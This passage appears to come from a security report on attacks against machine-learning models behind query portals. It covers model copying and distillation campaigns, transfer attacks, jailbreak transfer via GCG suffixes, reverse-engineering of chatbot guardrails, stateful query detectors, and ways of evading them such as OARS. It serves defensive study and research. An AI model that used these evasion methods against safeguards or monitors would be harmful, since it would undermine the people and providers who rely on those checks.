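In practice, most people who copy a model train a new one on its answers, without trying to recover its weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, which is how well it does the task, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same outputs as the original, including the wrong ones. Accuracy is enough for a competitor, but an attacker who plans to fool the original needs fidelity. A copy can be as accurate as the original and still have lower fidelity. If both are right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, they agree on only 80%.

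The attack on Proofpoint's e-mail filter is the clearest example of using a copy to attack a commercial product. Pearce and Landers collected e-mails with the filter's scores in their headers, and trained a small neural network to predict the score from the words. They then searched this copy for words that raised or lowered the score. According to MITRE's record, "calculation" and "asset" made a message look safer, while "software" and "unsub" made it look worse. E-mails they wrote using the copy got better scores from the real filter.

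The US government's public register of security flaws lists the weakness. The entry, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, describes the goal of such an attack as delivering malicious e-mails. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

An inexact copy was enough because Pearce and Landers only needed to know which words the filter scored favorably. A simple network that took only words as input could learn that from the filter's scores.

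### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Companies also copy language models to compete with them. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains a weaker one on the answers. The technique is common and legitimate, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Disputes arise when a developer distills a rival's model in violation of its terms of use.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of copying the abilities of its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which would not look unusual for a busy customer.

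Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to the company, the three used resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of other customers.

The prompts focused on programming, software tool use and reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step. A student model learns more from worked steps than from an answer alone. Others had Claude grade answers so that its grades could serve as the reward when training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

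Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in the accusations. It bases them on request data, internet addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but has published only descriptions of this evidence.

The White House later made a similar accusation in an April 2026 memo, saying that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

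In a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting by late 2024 and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also say the companies' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and check the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

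### From a copy to an attack

There is good evidence that attackers can use a copy of a classifier to fool the original. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues had the online service MetaMind train a digit classifier, which they could query only through its portal. They trained their own network to copy it, using the labels it gave to 6,400 inputs. To choose these inputs, they repeatedly altered the ones they had in the directions that changed the copy's answer fastest, which moved the inputs closer to the decision boundaries. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, 84% of the adversarial digits made using the copy fooled the original. With simpler copies and 800 queries each, the success rate was 96% against a model on Amazon's service and 89% against one on Google's.

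These results don't show how much the copying contributed. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks on digit classifiers also transfer from surrogates trained without the target's answers. Juuti and colleagues provided a better comparison in 2019 by testing several ways of copying classifiers of digits and road signs. With their improved methods, the share of attacks that transferred was up to 44 percentage points higher than with earlier ones. A better copy therefore makes attacks more likely to transfer, at least for small models.

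An attacker who copies a model queries the portal to build the copy, then can use it to prepare many attacks without further queries. Fooling an image classifier once takes fewer queries if the attacker targets the portal directly, since the best methods now need a few hundred queries or fewer per picture. Copying is more useful to someone who has many inputs to disguise, such as a spammer, or who can't risk a failed attempt on the real system.

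The inference is weaker for distilled language models. The campaigns that Anthropic described targeted programming and reasoning, and a copy trained on those answers learns little about what the original refuses. Anthropic considers such copies unlikely to keep its safeguards. According to the White House memo quoted in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, distillation also lets copiers deliberately strip out security protocols. In the same report, White House official Michael Kratsios says the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals.

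As with a stolen chatbot, anyone who wants forbidden help can ask a copy without safeguards directly. But such a copy is poorly suited to preparing a jailbreak, because methods such as GCG search for text that makes a refusing model comply, and the copy already complies.

An attacker could instead copy a chatbot's refusals by submitting many borderline requests and recording which ones it blocks. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (2025) did this with the safeguards of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. Its copies matched the originals' decisions more than 92% of the time, for less than $85 in fees. Attacks exploit a safeguard's rare mistakes, though, and a copy that agrees with the original on 92% of requests may not make the same ones.

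An early result suggests that distillation can pass on some weaknesses. In 2023, Zou and colleagues prepared their GCG suffixes mainly on versions of Vicuna, which had been trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The suffixes worked on about 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 2% to Claude 2, and the researchers suggested Vicuna's training might explain the difference. That can't be the whole explanation, because the suffixes also worked on 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, which Vicuna had not learned from. Claude 2 may just have been harder to attack.

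*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* describes an experiment that distilled one open-weight model from another using only harmless prompts. This made the two models represent text more similarly, and jailbreaks then transferred between them more often. A copy may therefore become a better surrogate even if nobody has trained it on refusals. The experiment does not show how well this works for a copy of a much larger closed model, whose internal numbers the attacker never sees.

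The copy's starting model may also matter. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues made a language model express a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model picked up the preference only if both had started from the same base model. If hidden weaknesses spread the same way, an attacker would get the most useful copy by distilling a fine-tuned model into the public base model it came from.

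## Limiting what a portal gives away

A portal's owner can make each answer less informative, or make it harder for one attacker to collect many answers. Both measures also affect honest customers, who send nearly all the queries.

### Coarser answers

The mildest restriction is rounding. A portal that rounds its probabilities to two decimals hides the effect of a small change to one input of the made-up 1,000-input classifier. But the attacker can find a point where the rounded answer switches from 0.77 to 0.78 and use it like a decision boundary. Finding that point adds only about a dozen queries to the original 1,001. Rounding is more useful against the exact recovery of deep networks, which needed answers with 64-bit precision.

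A stricter portal returns only the top label. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) measured how many queries targeted attacks needed with and without scores. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack took a median of 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels alone. On ImageNet, the median was 10,213 with scores, but with labels alone more than half of the attempts were unfinished after 100,000 queries.

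This protection is weaker against an attacker who switches to a method that doesn't use scores. One such method, HopSkipJump, took a median of 957 queries on CIFAR-10 and 12,625 on ImageNet in the same tests. The comparison with NES is rough, because the tests limited the change to each value for NES and the overall change for HopSkipJump. For attackers who accept any wrong answer, the newest label-only methods need only two to three times as many queries as the Square Attack does with scores.

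Limiting what a portal reveals also takes useful information away from honest customers. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor, for instance, has to know which cases are uncertain. A few broad grades may be enough for that. For example, the commercial detector of indecent images that Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) attacked in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* grades each picture from 1 to 5.

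For a language model, the equivalent step is to withhold token probabilities. This deprives developers of a useful way to judge how sure a model is of its answer. Unless another feature reveals the same information, withholding the probabilities makes random searches for jailbreaks harder, but it doesn't hinder attackers who reword their requests.

### Random noise

An owner can also blur the answers. Suppose the portal adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every score of the 1,000-input classifier. Raising one value by 0.1 shifts the score by only 0.005, so a single pair of answers reveals almost nothing. The attacker can send both queries k times and compare the averages. The noise in the difference is then

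0.05 × √(2/k)

With k = 800, this is 0.0025, half the size of the shift, so the attacker gets the sign of the weight right about 98% of the time. The attack now takes about 800,000 queries instead of 1,001.

That is a large increase, but the attacker can avoid most of it by raising each value by 1 instead of 0.1. The shift grows to 0.05, eight repetitions are enough, and the total falls to about 8,000. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) derives a general version of this for noise that the owner adds to the input, showing that the protection depends on how large the noise is relative to the changes the attacker makes while probing. Larger changes have no drawback for the attacker when the model is linear, but they make the measured slopes of a neural network less accurate, so noise protects a neural network better.

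*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) tested adding noise to the output probabilities as a defense against two early score-based attacks. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 left the model's accuracy unchanged and made the attacks much less successful, even when the attacker averaged several answers and ran the attack for twice as long. But an attacker who had the model's weights overcame the noise by averaging a few samples.

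Noise this small rarely changes the top label, so a label-only attacker can ignore it. The same is true of schemes that deliberately distort the scores to mislead an attack. Noise in the input does affect labels, because it moves the decision boundary slightly at every query and can make a bisection search settle on the wrong point. But it also gives honest users some wrong answers, and the same X-ray might get a different answer the second time. Qin and colleagues reduce these errors by fine-tuning the model on noisy pictures, so that it stays accurate with more noise.

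### Rate limits and identity checks

With a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days if the attacker uses one account and two days with fifty. Few commercial portals could set the limit that low. Debenedetti and colleagues note that Facebook lets people upload 1,000 pictures to an album at once. Attacks have also become short enough to work under strict limits. DPAttack needs 180 queries on average, which would take one account two days under the same limit, and the 20-query attacks on commercial image services would fit into one day.

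A limit restrains a person only if extra accounts are hard to get. Providers can ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document for API access to some of its advanced models. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so verifying fifty within that period would take fifty people's documents. Such checks exclude customers who have no accepted document and create another collection of sensitive data that could leak. Attackers can also buy stolen access to accounts that have already passed the checks, as in the criminal trade that Fireworks described.

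The alternative is to work out which accounts are linked. In one of the copying campaigns against Claude, Anthropic found accounts that shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic. The company then tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which the copiers had often used to gain access.

An operation with thousands of accounts leaves many traces for an investigator to connect. Someone who wants to disguise one picture may need only a handful of accounts, and these are much harder to link.

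### Detecting attacks across queries

Most query attacks submit long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers seldom do. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) used this difference to build a detector in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. A neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers. The detector compares each new query with the 50 most similar earlier ones from the same account and raises an alarm if the average distance is too small. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would cause a false alarm.

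On CIFAR-10, the label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377 alarms per adversarial picture, and the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and set off 288. If the owner closes the account at each alarm, the attacker needs that many accounts. Both attacks still succeeded every time. Attackers who knew about the detector could disguise their queries, for example by randomly changing the brightness. The best disguise came from a neural network trained to make pictures look different without changing their label. It reduced alarms to 97, with a success rate of 76%.

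The two undisguised attacks set off about one alarm every 51 queries. The detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and starts over after each alarm, so an attack of fewer than 50 queries sets off none. Such short attacks were rare in 2019, but DPAttack often needs no more queries than that.

Blacklight, the detector that Li and colleagues built, needs only one similar earlier picture and searches the queries from all accounts. It works as follows:

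1. It rounds the colour values to coarse steps of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255, which removes most small changes.
2. It cuts the picture into overlapping strips of 20 or 50 values and computes a hash of each, a code that changes completely if anything in the strip changes. The calculation includes a secret number, so attackers can't work out the codes themselves.
3. It keeps 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint.
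4. It rejects the query if more than 25 of these hashes match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four sets of pictures. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. It flagged at least 95% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where the share ranged from 62% to 95%. When the flagged queries were rejected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The owner has to delete old fingerprints from time to time, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the next deletion. If the owner deletes them once a day, even the fastest attack would take about three years this way.

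The false-alarm rate comes from tests on unrelated photographs, which are a favourable case. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on sequences of stills from fixed cameras, where the background hardly changes. Blacklight flagged all 100 harmless sequences in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 of 100 in the ImageNet test. When they adjusted it until these false alarms stopped, it caught only 53% and 41% of the attacks, respectively.

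### How attackers got past the detectors

Rejecting a query also gives the attacker information. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, OARS, that uses rejections to evade the detector. OARS first submits pictures that differ by varying amounts and uses bisection to find the smallest difference that the portal accepts. It then runs an ordinary attack with steps of about that size. Whenever the portal rejects a query, OARS draws another at random and continues.

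They tried OARS with six attacks on four detectors, including Blacklight. For every combination of detector and data set they tested, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, OARS raised the success rate of NES with scores from 0% to 99%. The attack used an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against a model without a detector. At commercial prices, getting past a detector added from less than a dollar to about $18 to the cost of an attack. Getting past the detector of Chen and colleagues, which closes accounts, did not require OARS. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded with an average of two accounts, and HopSkipJump with 21.

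Stricter settings did not solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold so that it also flagged pictures that were less alike, false alarms rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still worked more than 63% of the time. The Square Attack still succeeded 95% of the time when Blacklight ran together with a second detector. The portal could return random labels instead of openly rejecting queries, but attackers could probably recognise these from the pattern of answers. An honest customer who submitted the same picture twice might also get a wrong label.

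Two later attacks got past Blacklight without studying its rejections first. Lee and colleagues changed one value in each strip by a full rounding step, which alters nearly all the hashes while barely changing the picture. Liu and colleagues added randomness to DPAttack, and Blacklight detected none of their attacks on ImageNet.

Newer detectors look at whole series of queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that links each new picture to the most similar earlier ones. An attack's queries form a tree that unrelated pictures don't, because the attack tries many variations of one picture, moves on to a better one and tries variations of that. The detector reduced the average success rate of OARS attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight, and its false alarm rate was 0.04%. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports detecting OARS attacks within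 three queries on average and stopping all of them.

Lee and colleagues' own detector adds a check on the model's scores. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The scores for a series of camera stills should go up and down without a trend. In the test with the camera sequences, the detector caught every attack and raised no false alarms. In a longer mixed stream of ImageNet pictures, it wrongly flagged an average of 6% of harmless queries, compared with 42% for Blacklight.

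The evidence that it resists OARS is weak. The OARS attacks failed on all 20 pictures tested from each data set. But on CIFAR-10 they also failed every time against Blacklight, which Feng and colleagues had beaten with the same two attacks 82% and 98% of the time, so the new runs must have been weaker. OARS is also older than all three of these detectors, and someone who designed an attack for one of them might do better. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) argues that tests of such defences are reliable only if the attacker adapts properly.

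### Queries that do not resemble each other

Comparing queries works less well for text, because an attacker can express the same request in very different words. Feng and colleagues tested an attack that replaces words with synonyms to make a classifier misjudge film reviews. Blacklight reduced its success rate from 100% to 0%. After they adapted the attack to add and remove words and spaces, it succeeded 78% of the time, with about 20% of the words changed. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot has even more freedom, since no part of the request has to stay the same. But honest requests often resemble each other, because many apps send the same long instructions with every question.

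Someone copying a model has no reason to send similar queries. Any 1,001 sufficiently different inputs are enough to find the weights of the made-up classifier, and a developer who distils a chatbot wants prompts on as many subjects as possible. In 2019 Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, a detector that instead checks the overall pattern of a customer's queries and raises an alarm if the distances between them do not follow a bell curve. Chen, Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker can add dummy queries until the distances fit the curve.

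Nor can any detector of this kind catch an attack that someone has prepared on a surrogate.

### Counting the attacker's mistakes

On a website that blocks indecent pictures, a harmless upload costs the user next to nothing, while a blocked one may lead to a warning or a ban. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of all queries, and c₀ is the small cost of each one. Q_flagged is the number of queries the model puts in the forbidden class, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each. If a flagged query leads to a ban, c_flagged may be thousands of times larger than c₀.

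Ordinary attacks do badly by this measure because they were designed to reduce the total number of queries, whether or not those queries are flagged. On ImageNet, with the original class treated as forbidden, HopSkipJump took 3,591 queries to bring the change to the image within the usual limit of 8/255, and the model flagged 1,789 of them. RayS needed only 328 queries, but the model flagged 244 of them.

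An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries in total. Suppose the attacker wants to locate the decision boundary among 10,000 possible positions between an allowed picture and a forbidden one. Bisection takes about 14 queries, and the model flags about half of them. Starting from the allowed picture and moving forward one position at a time may take 10,000 queries, but the model flags only the last. A compromise is to move forward 100 positions at a time until the model flags a query, then go back 100 positions and continue one at a time. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

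Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks in this way. Their version of RayS needed less than half as many flagged queries as the original, but two to three times as many queries overall. HopSkipJump was harder to adapt because it mostly tests random directions at the boundary, where about half the queries are flagged whatever the attacker does. Reducing its flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 took at least 350 times as many unflagged queries.

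They also attacked the commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures. The original RayS needed 172 flagged queries to bring the median change down to 32/255, and the new version needed 79. A change of that size is visible but leaves the content recognisable. If a website closed an account after ten blocked pictures, the attacker would need 18 accounts with the original RayS and eight with the new version.

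Such a rule would rarely affect honest users. Someone who uploads 1,000 harmless pictures to a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will have one picture blocked on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of having ten or more blocked is about one in nine million. But the errors may not be independent, since a filter that wrongly blocks one beach photograph may block the whole album. A limit of three would stop more attackers, but about 8% of these honest users would reach it. Some attackers would stay below either limit, because the shortest attacks take only about 20 queries in total.

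Counting detected attempts therefore shows how hard an attack is better than counting all queries does, but only if detection has consequences, and often it has none. The commercial detector in the test charges the same for every picture, because its customers are supposed to send it indecent ones. If a website uses a detector that anybody can rent, attackers can practise on the rented version and upload only the finished picture to the website.

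Blocked requests are also useful evidence against people who probe chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack eventually got past the classifiers that guard leading models, but the classifiers flagged many of its requests in the process. The researchers recommended monitoring requests in batches, because each one may look unremarkable alone.

### Measures against copying

Providers counter large-scale copying mainly by linking accounts and recognising typical prompts, such as thousands of requests to grade answers in the same format. The number of queries is a poor sign of copying because campaigns vary widely in size. Lawfare reports that Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, less than 1% of the number that Anthropic counted in the campaigns against Claude. A provider could quietly give suspected copiers worse answers, but the September 2026 US advisory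 says that the Chinese companies check for this. Wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing why.

Providers can also withhold the material most useful for training a copy. Since 2024, OpenAI has shown users only summaries of the reasoning its models go through before answering, which makes it harder for customers to find out why an answer went wrong. Anthropic reported that copiers have partly got round such limits by asking for a written explanation of a finished answer. A provider can't refuse these requests without also refusing students who want to see how a problem is solved.

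A watermark helps a model's owner prove afterwards that a copy came from a particular portal. For classifiers, Szyller and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the portal deliberately give wrong answers to fewer than 0.5% of queries and record them. A copy trained on the answers learns many of the same mistakes, which an independent model would be very unlikely to share. But some honest customers also receive wrong answers, which is hard to justify in medicine.

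For text, the provider can use a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves before each word, and make the model favour one half slightly. If T tokens of text contain g from the favoured half, the owner computes

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text gives values near zero. With 560 favoured tokens out of 1,000, z is 3.8, a score that fewer than one in 10,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that a model trained on marked text picks up a trace of the same preference, which the owner can detect in the copy's output. Pan and colleagues showed in 2025 that copiers can remove the trace by paraphrasing the text before training or by cancelling the preference in the finished copy.

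Even a watermark that survives is useful only if the owner can examine the copy. The owner may get that chance when a competitor sells the copy, but a spammer who uses a copied filter at home to prepare messages never has to show it to anyone.

### Settings that the evidence supports

A spam or upload filter rarely needs to return more than its decision, and it can give the same message whichever safeguard blocked the input. It should count blocked attempts per person where it can link accounts, and delay the penalty. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest closing accounts only at fixed query counts, each about 10% higher than the last. The attacker then can't tell which query triggered the alarm, and the delay allows at most about 10% more queries per account.

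An image-labelling service has a harder problem, because it sells the labels and scores. It can offer broad grades by default and give exact scores to verified customers. A detector of similar queries is still worth running against attackers who use standard tools, but it raises so many false alarms on camera footage that it should alert a person instead of rejecting queries automatically.

None of these settings stops an attack of 20 queries or one prepared on a surrogate, so the model itself has to be harder to fool. Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined their detector with a form of adversarial training that uses attacks prepared on other models. The success rate of one-step transfer attacks fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, no higher than the model's error rate on unaltered pictures. But that error rate had nearly doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%, which meant more wrong answers for honest customers.

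For chatbots, the best-supported restriction is to keep customers from combining token probabilities with features that change them. Few customers need both in one request, and the combination made it cheap to steal a model's last layer. Providers can reserve token probabilities for verified developers and review blocked requests across linked accounts. A limit on all requests should mainly slow large-scale copying, because some jailbreaks take too few attempts to reach the limit.

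## What each route is worth to an attacker, and where protection should go

An owner who can't guard the weights, the training data and the portal equally well needs to know how much each would help an attacker. Fenaux and Kerschbaum took published results from recent papers on attacks against image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knew. The table shows the share of pictures that undefended models got wrong, with any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker.

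| What the attacker has | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely architectures, training method, unrelated data | not listed | 47% |
| Likely architectures, training method, training data | 72%, 80% and 93% | 93% |
| Scores only | 98.5% | 100% |
| Labels only | 99.5% | not listed |
| Weights | 96% to 100% | 100% |

(Fenaux and Kerschbaum set aside a fourth transfer attack on ImageNet, which had a result for only one network, 19%. They also give the 96% as 99% in a more detailed table. If that is the right figure, the range for weights is 97% to 100%.)

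The results in the table can't be compared directly, because they come from different papers, which tested different networks and set different limits on the change to the picture. Taken literally, they would mean that an attacker is usually better off with labels than with weights, which can't be true because anyone with the weights can work out the labels. The transfer attack that reached 93% could change every colour value by up to 10/256, while the one that reached 80% could rewrite 1,024 pixels completely. The label-only attack had a limit on the overall length of the change, and the score-based attack moved pixels around.

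The success rates also include mistakes that the models make without any attack. The undefended ImageNet networks got about 25% of unaltered pictures wrong. The weakest of the three transfer attacks raised the error rate of one network, Inception-v3, from 23.8% to 45.4%, so it fooled the network on only about 28% of the pictures previously classified correctly. The same calculation gives about 91% for the best transfer attack across five networks.

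The table also doesn't show how many queries an attack takes. A transfer attack takes one, while an attack through the portal may take anywhere from a few to millions. Every route works against an undefended model if the attacker is patient, but the routes differ mainly in how many chances the owner has to notice the attack.

### What training data and weights add

The gap between 47% and 93% on CIFAR-10 suggests that training data matters a great deal for transfer, as Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude. But the two attacks used different methods, and the 47% attack was tested on one custom-built target while the 93% attack was tested on five standard ones. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) support the conclusion with their own tests in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*. They found that many supposedly black-box transfer attacks implicitly rely on the target's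 training set or its number of classes, which inflates their success rates.

However, general-purpose public models can now replace much of that knowledge. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used only the public encoder CLIP, a public collection of unrelated pictures and the names of the target's classes. CLIP turns texts as well as pictures into lists of numbers, and gives a picture and its description similar lists. The researchers looked for a single pattern T that they could add to any picture x to push it towards a wanted class. They chose T to maximise

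cos(E(x + T) − E(x), E(wanted class) − E(true class))

averaged over many pictures, where E is CLIP's list of numbers for a picture or a text. Adding T to a picture of a dog should therefore shift CLIP's numbers in the same direction as replacing the word "dog" with "car". Subtracting E(x) removes whatever is peculiar to the unrelated pictures.

The pattern made models choose the wanted class up to 99.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. These are the best results among 85 models on four test sets, not averages. Even so, an owner probably gains little by hiding training pictures of common objects. CLIP probably recognizes factory defects or medical scans less well, but Xu and colleagues report success rates above 90% with as few as four example pictures per class where CLIP did not recognize the class names.

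Weights matter more when the model is defended, though this isn't visible in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's averages. On defended CIFAR-10 models, they list an average of 47.5% for a transfer attack that used the training data and about 42% for each of two strong attacks that used the weights. The 47.5% seems to be an error, because the five results behind it average 42.5%. Even with the corrected figure, the weights appear to add nothing on average.

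But the attacks faced different defences. Four of the five targets of the transfer attack had been trained on attacks prepared on other models, which is a weaker form of adversarial training. The fifth used the kind of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced, and the attack raised its error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%. Mądry and colleagues' own defended network, which had nearly the same error rate on unaltered pictures, got 54% wrong when the attacker had its weights and ran twenty steps of PGD. An owner with a good defence therefore has more to lose from a leak of the weights than the table suggests.

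### Attacks that combine routes

Attackers can combine routes. Suya, Chi and colleagues (*Hybrid Batch Attacks*, 2019) used surrogate models to alter each picture, then submitted it to the target. If the altered picture failed, they used it as the starting point for a query attack, which still had to stay within ε of the original.

On CIFAR-10, they tried to make the target put 1,000 pictures into the class it considered least likely, using its scores. The surrogates alone were enough for 636 pictures, at one query each. The query attack then succeeded on another 346, at an average of 781 queries per success, including those spent on failures. The average cost of a success was therefore

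(1,000 + 346 × 781) / 982 ≈ 276 queries

The same query attack took 1,203 queries per success without surrogates. Surrogates lowered that number partly because some pictures needed no search, and partly because better starting points reduced the queries per search from 2,143 to 781.

On ImageNet, only 3.4% of the pictures worked at the first attempt. The average number of queries needed with NES fell from 18,797 to 14,430, almost entirely because of the starting points.

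Ordinary surrogates hardly helped against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They cut the number of queries by 4%, from 2,632 to 2,532, even though any wrong class now counted as a success. With adversarially trained surrogates, the reduction rose to about 20%, and the share of pictures that fooled the model at the first attempt rose from 10.1% to 40.7%. But those surrogates did badly against ordinary models, and no combination that the researchers tried worked well against both kinds. If the owner doesn't disclose the adversarial training, an attacker has to guess which surrogates to use.

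Suya and colleagues also tried to guide the search with the surrogates' gradients, but found them almost at right angles to the target's. Later methods have made better use of surrogates. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which uses surrogates to learn which patterns of change tend to work. It transfers part of this knowledge to the target and adjusts the rest with queries. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes TREMBA, which uses surrogates to train a network that generates attacks, then searches that network's outputs with queries. Xu and colleagues report that their universal pattern can reduce the number of queries existing attacks need by nearly 80%.

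An attacker who can choose among many pictures saves even more queries. Suya and colleagues considered someone who has 100 ImageNet pictures and needs to fool the model with only ten of them. Attacking the most promising pictures first took less than 30% of the queries that a random order would have.

Published comparisons often miss such combinations. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 attacks and found that some papers gave their new attack more knowledge than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, the new attack lost its claimed advantage once the older attack also had surrogates.

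They also found that research is uneven. Their attack on portals that return only the few highest scores is the best so far, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An attacker could ignore the scores and use a label-only attack, so an owner shouldn't conclude that showing a few scores is safer than showing none.

A query limit is therefore too high if the owner set it by testing only attacks that start without a surrogate model. The tests should give the attacker the best surrogate that anyone can download.

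### The dispute over secrecy

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Many researchers apply the same principle to AI models and want owners to test a model as if the attacker knew its architecture, weights, training data and defences.

The main argument for this is the record of defences that nobody had tested this way. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they examined, and they argue that a defence has to withstand attacks that don't exist yet. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, a paper from June 2026, describes the same cycle continuing, with researchers proposing defences and others breaking them once they take the design into account.

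Secrecy can also keep outsiders from finding out how secure a model is. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies update closed chatbots without announcing it, so researchers often can't tell which version they have tested. If an attack stops working, the company may have made the model more secure or only added a filter against that attack. With image classifiers, researchers had full access to the model and could measure how well each defence worked by designing attacks against it, though defending against small changes to pictures remains a largely unsolved problem.

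The comparison with ciphers is imperfect because weights make a poor key. An attacker can learn something about them from the portal's answers, and replacing them leaves many of the old weaknesses in place. Secrecy is therefore less reliable for models than for ciphers, but nobody has yet built a model that stays secure without any secrecy.

Those who defend secrecy argue that it makes attacks more expensive. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues write that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so a defence only has to make attacking more expensive than it is worth. They see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

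*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper from May 2026, goes further for programs that detect network intrusions. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit there, because an outsider can neither see such a program's gradients nor query it. That reasoning applies less well to a model behind a public portal.

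Much of the disagreement disappears once an owner treats testing a model and choosing its defences as separate decisions. Testing with full knowledge takes little extra effort, since the owner already has the weights, and it shows how bad things could get after a leak. The tests have to include query attacks and attacks designed for the defence, because a defence that hides the model's gradients may otherwise make it look safer than it is. Access controls determine how many attackers obtain full knowledge. The remaining dispute is whether to use a defence such as adversarial training, which typically lowers accuracy by eight or more percentage points, if hardly any attacker has the weights.

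### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing websites, the fake pages that criminals use to collect passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not classify some 9,000 pages with confidence, so they went to human experts. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked at a small number of the others and found tricks that criminals had used for decades.

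This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. Gradient attacks often produce wrong answers with high confidence, so pages that had fooled the detector completely would not have been included. An incident database also depends on someone noticing and reporting the incident, and a successful adversarial picture looks like an ordinary one. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

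They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. A criminal may not find it worthwhile to save 288 queries if the attack takes much longer to prepare.

Attackers have to get past other defenses besides the model. Facebook's spam filter, another case, has four layers. The early layers combine machine learning with simpler methods to stop large-scale attacks, including those that use many queries. Deep neural networks are most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The filter's decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which message caused which reaction.

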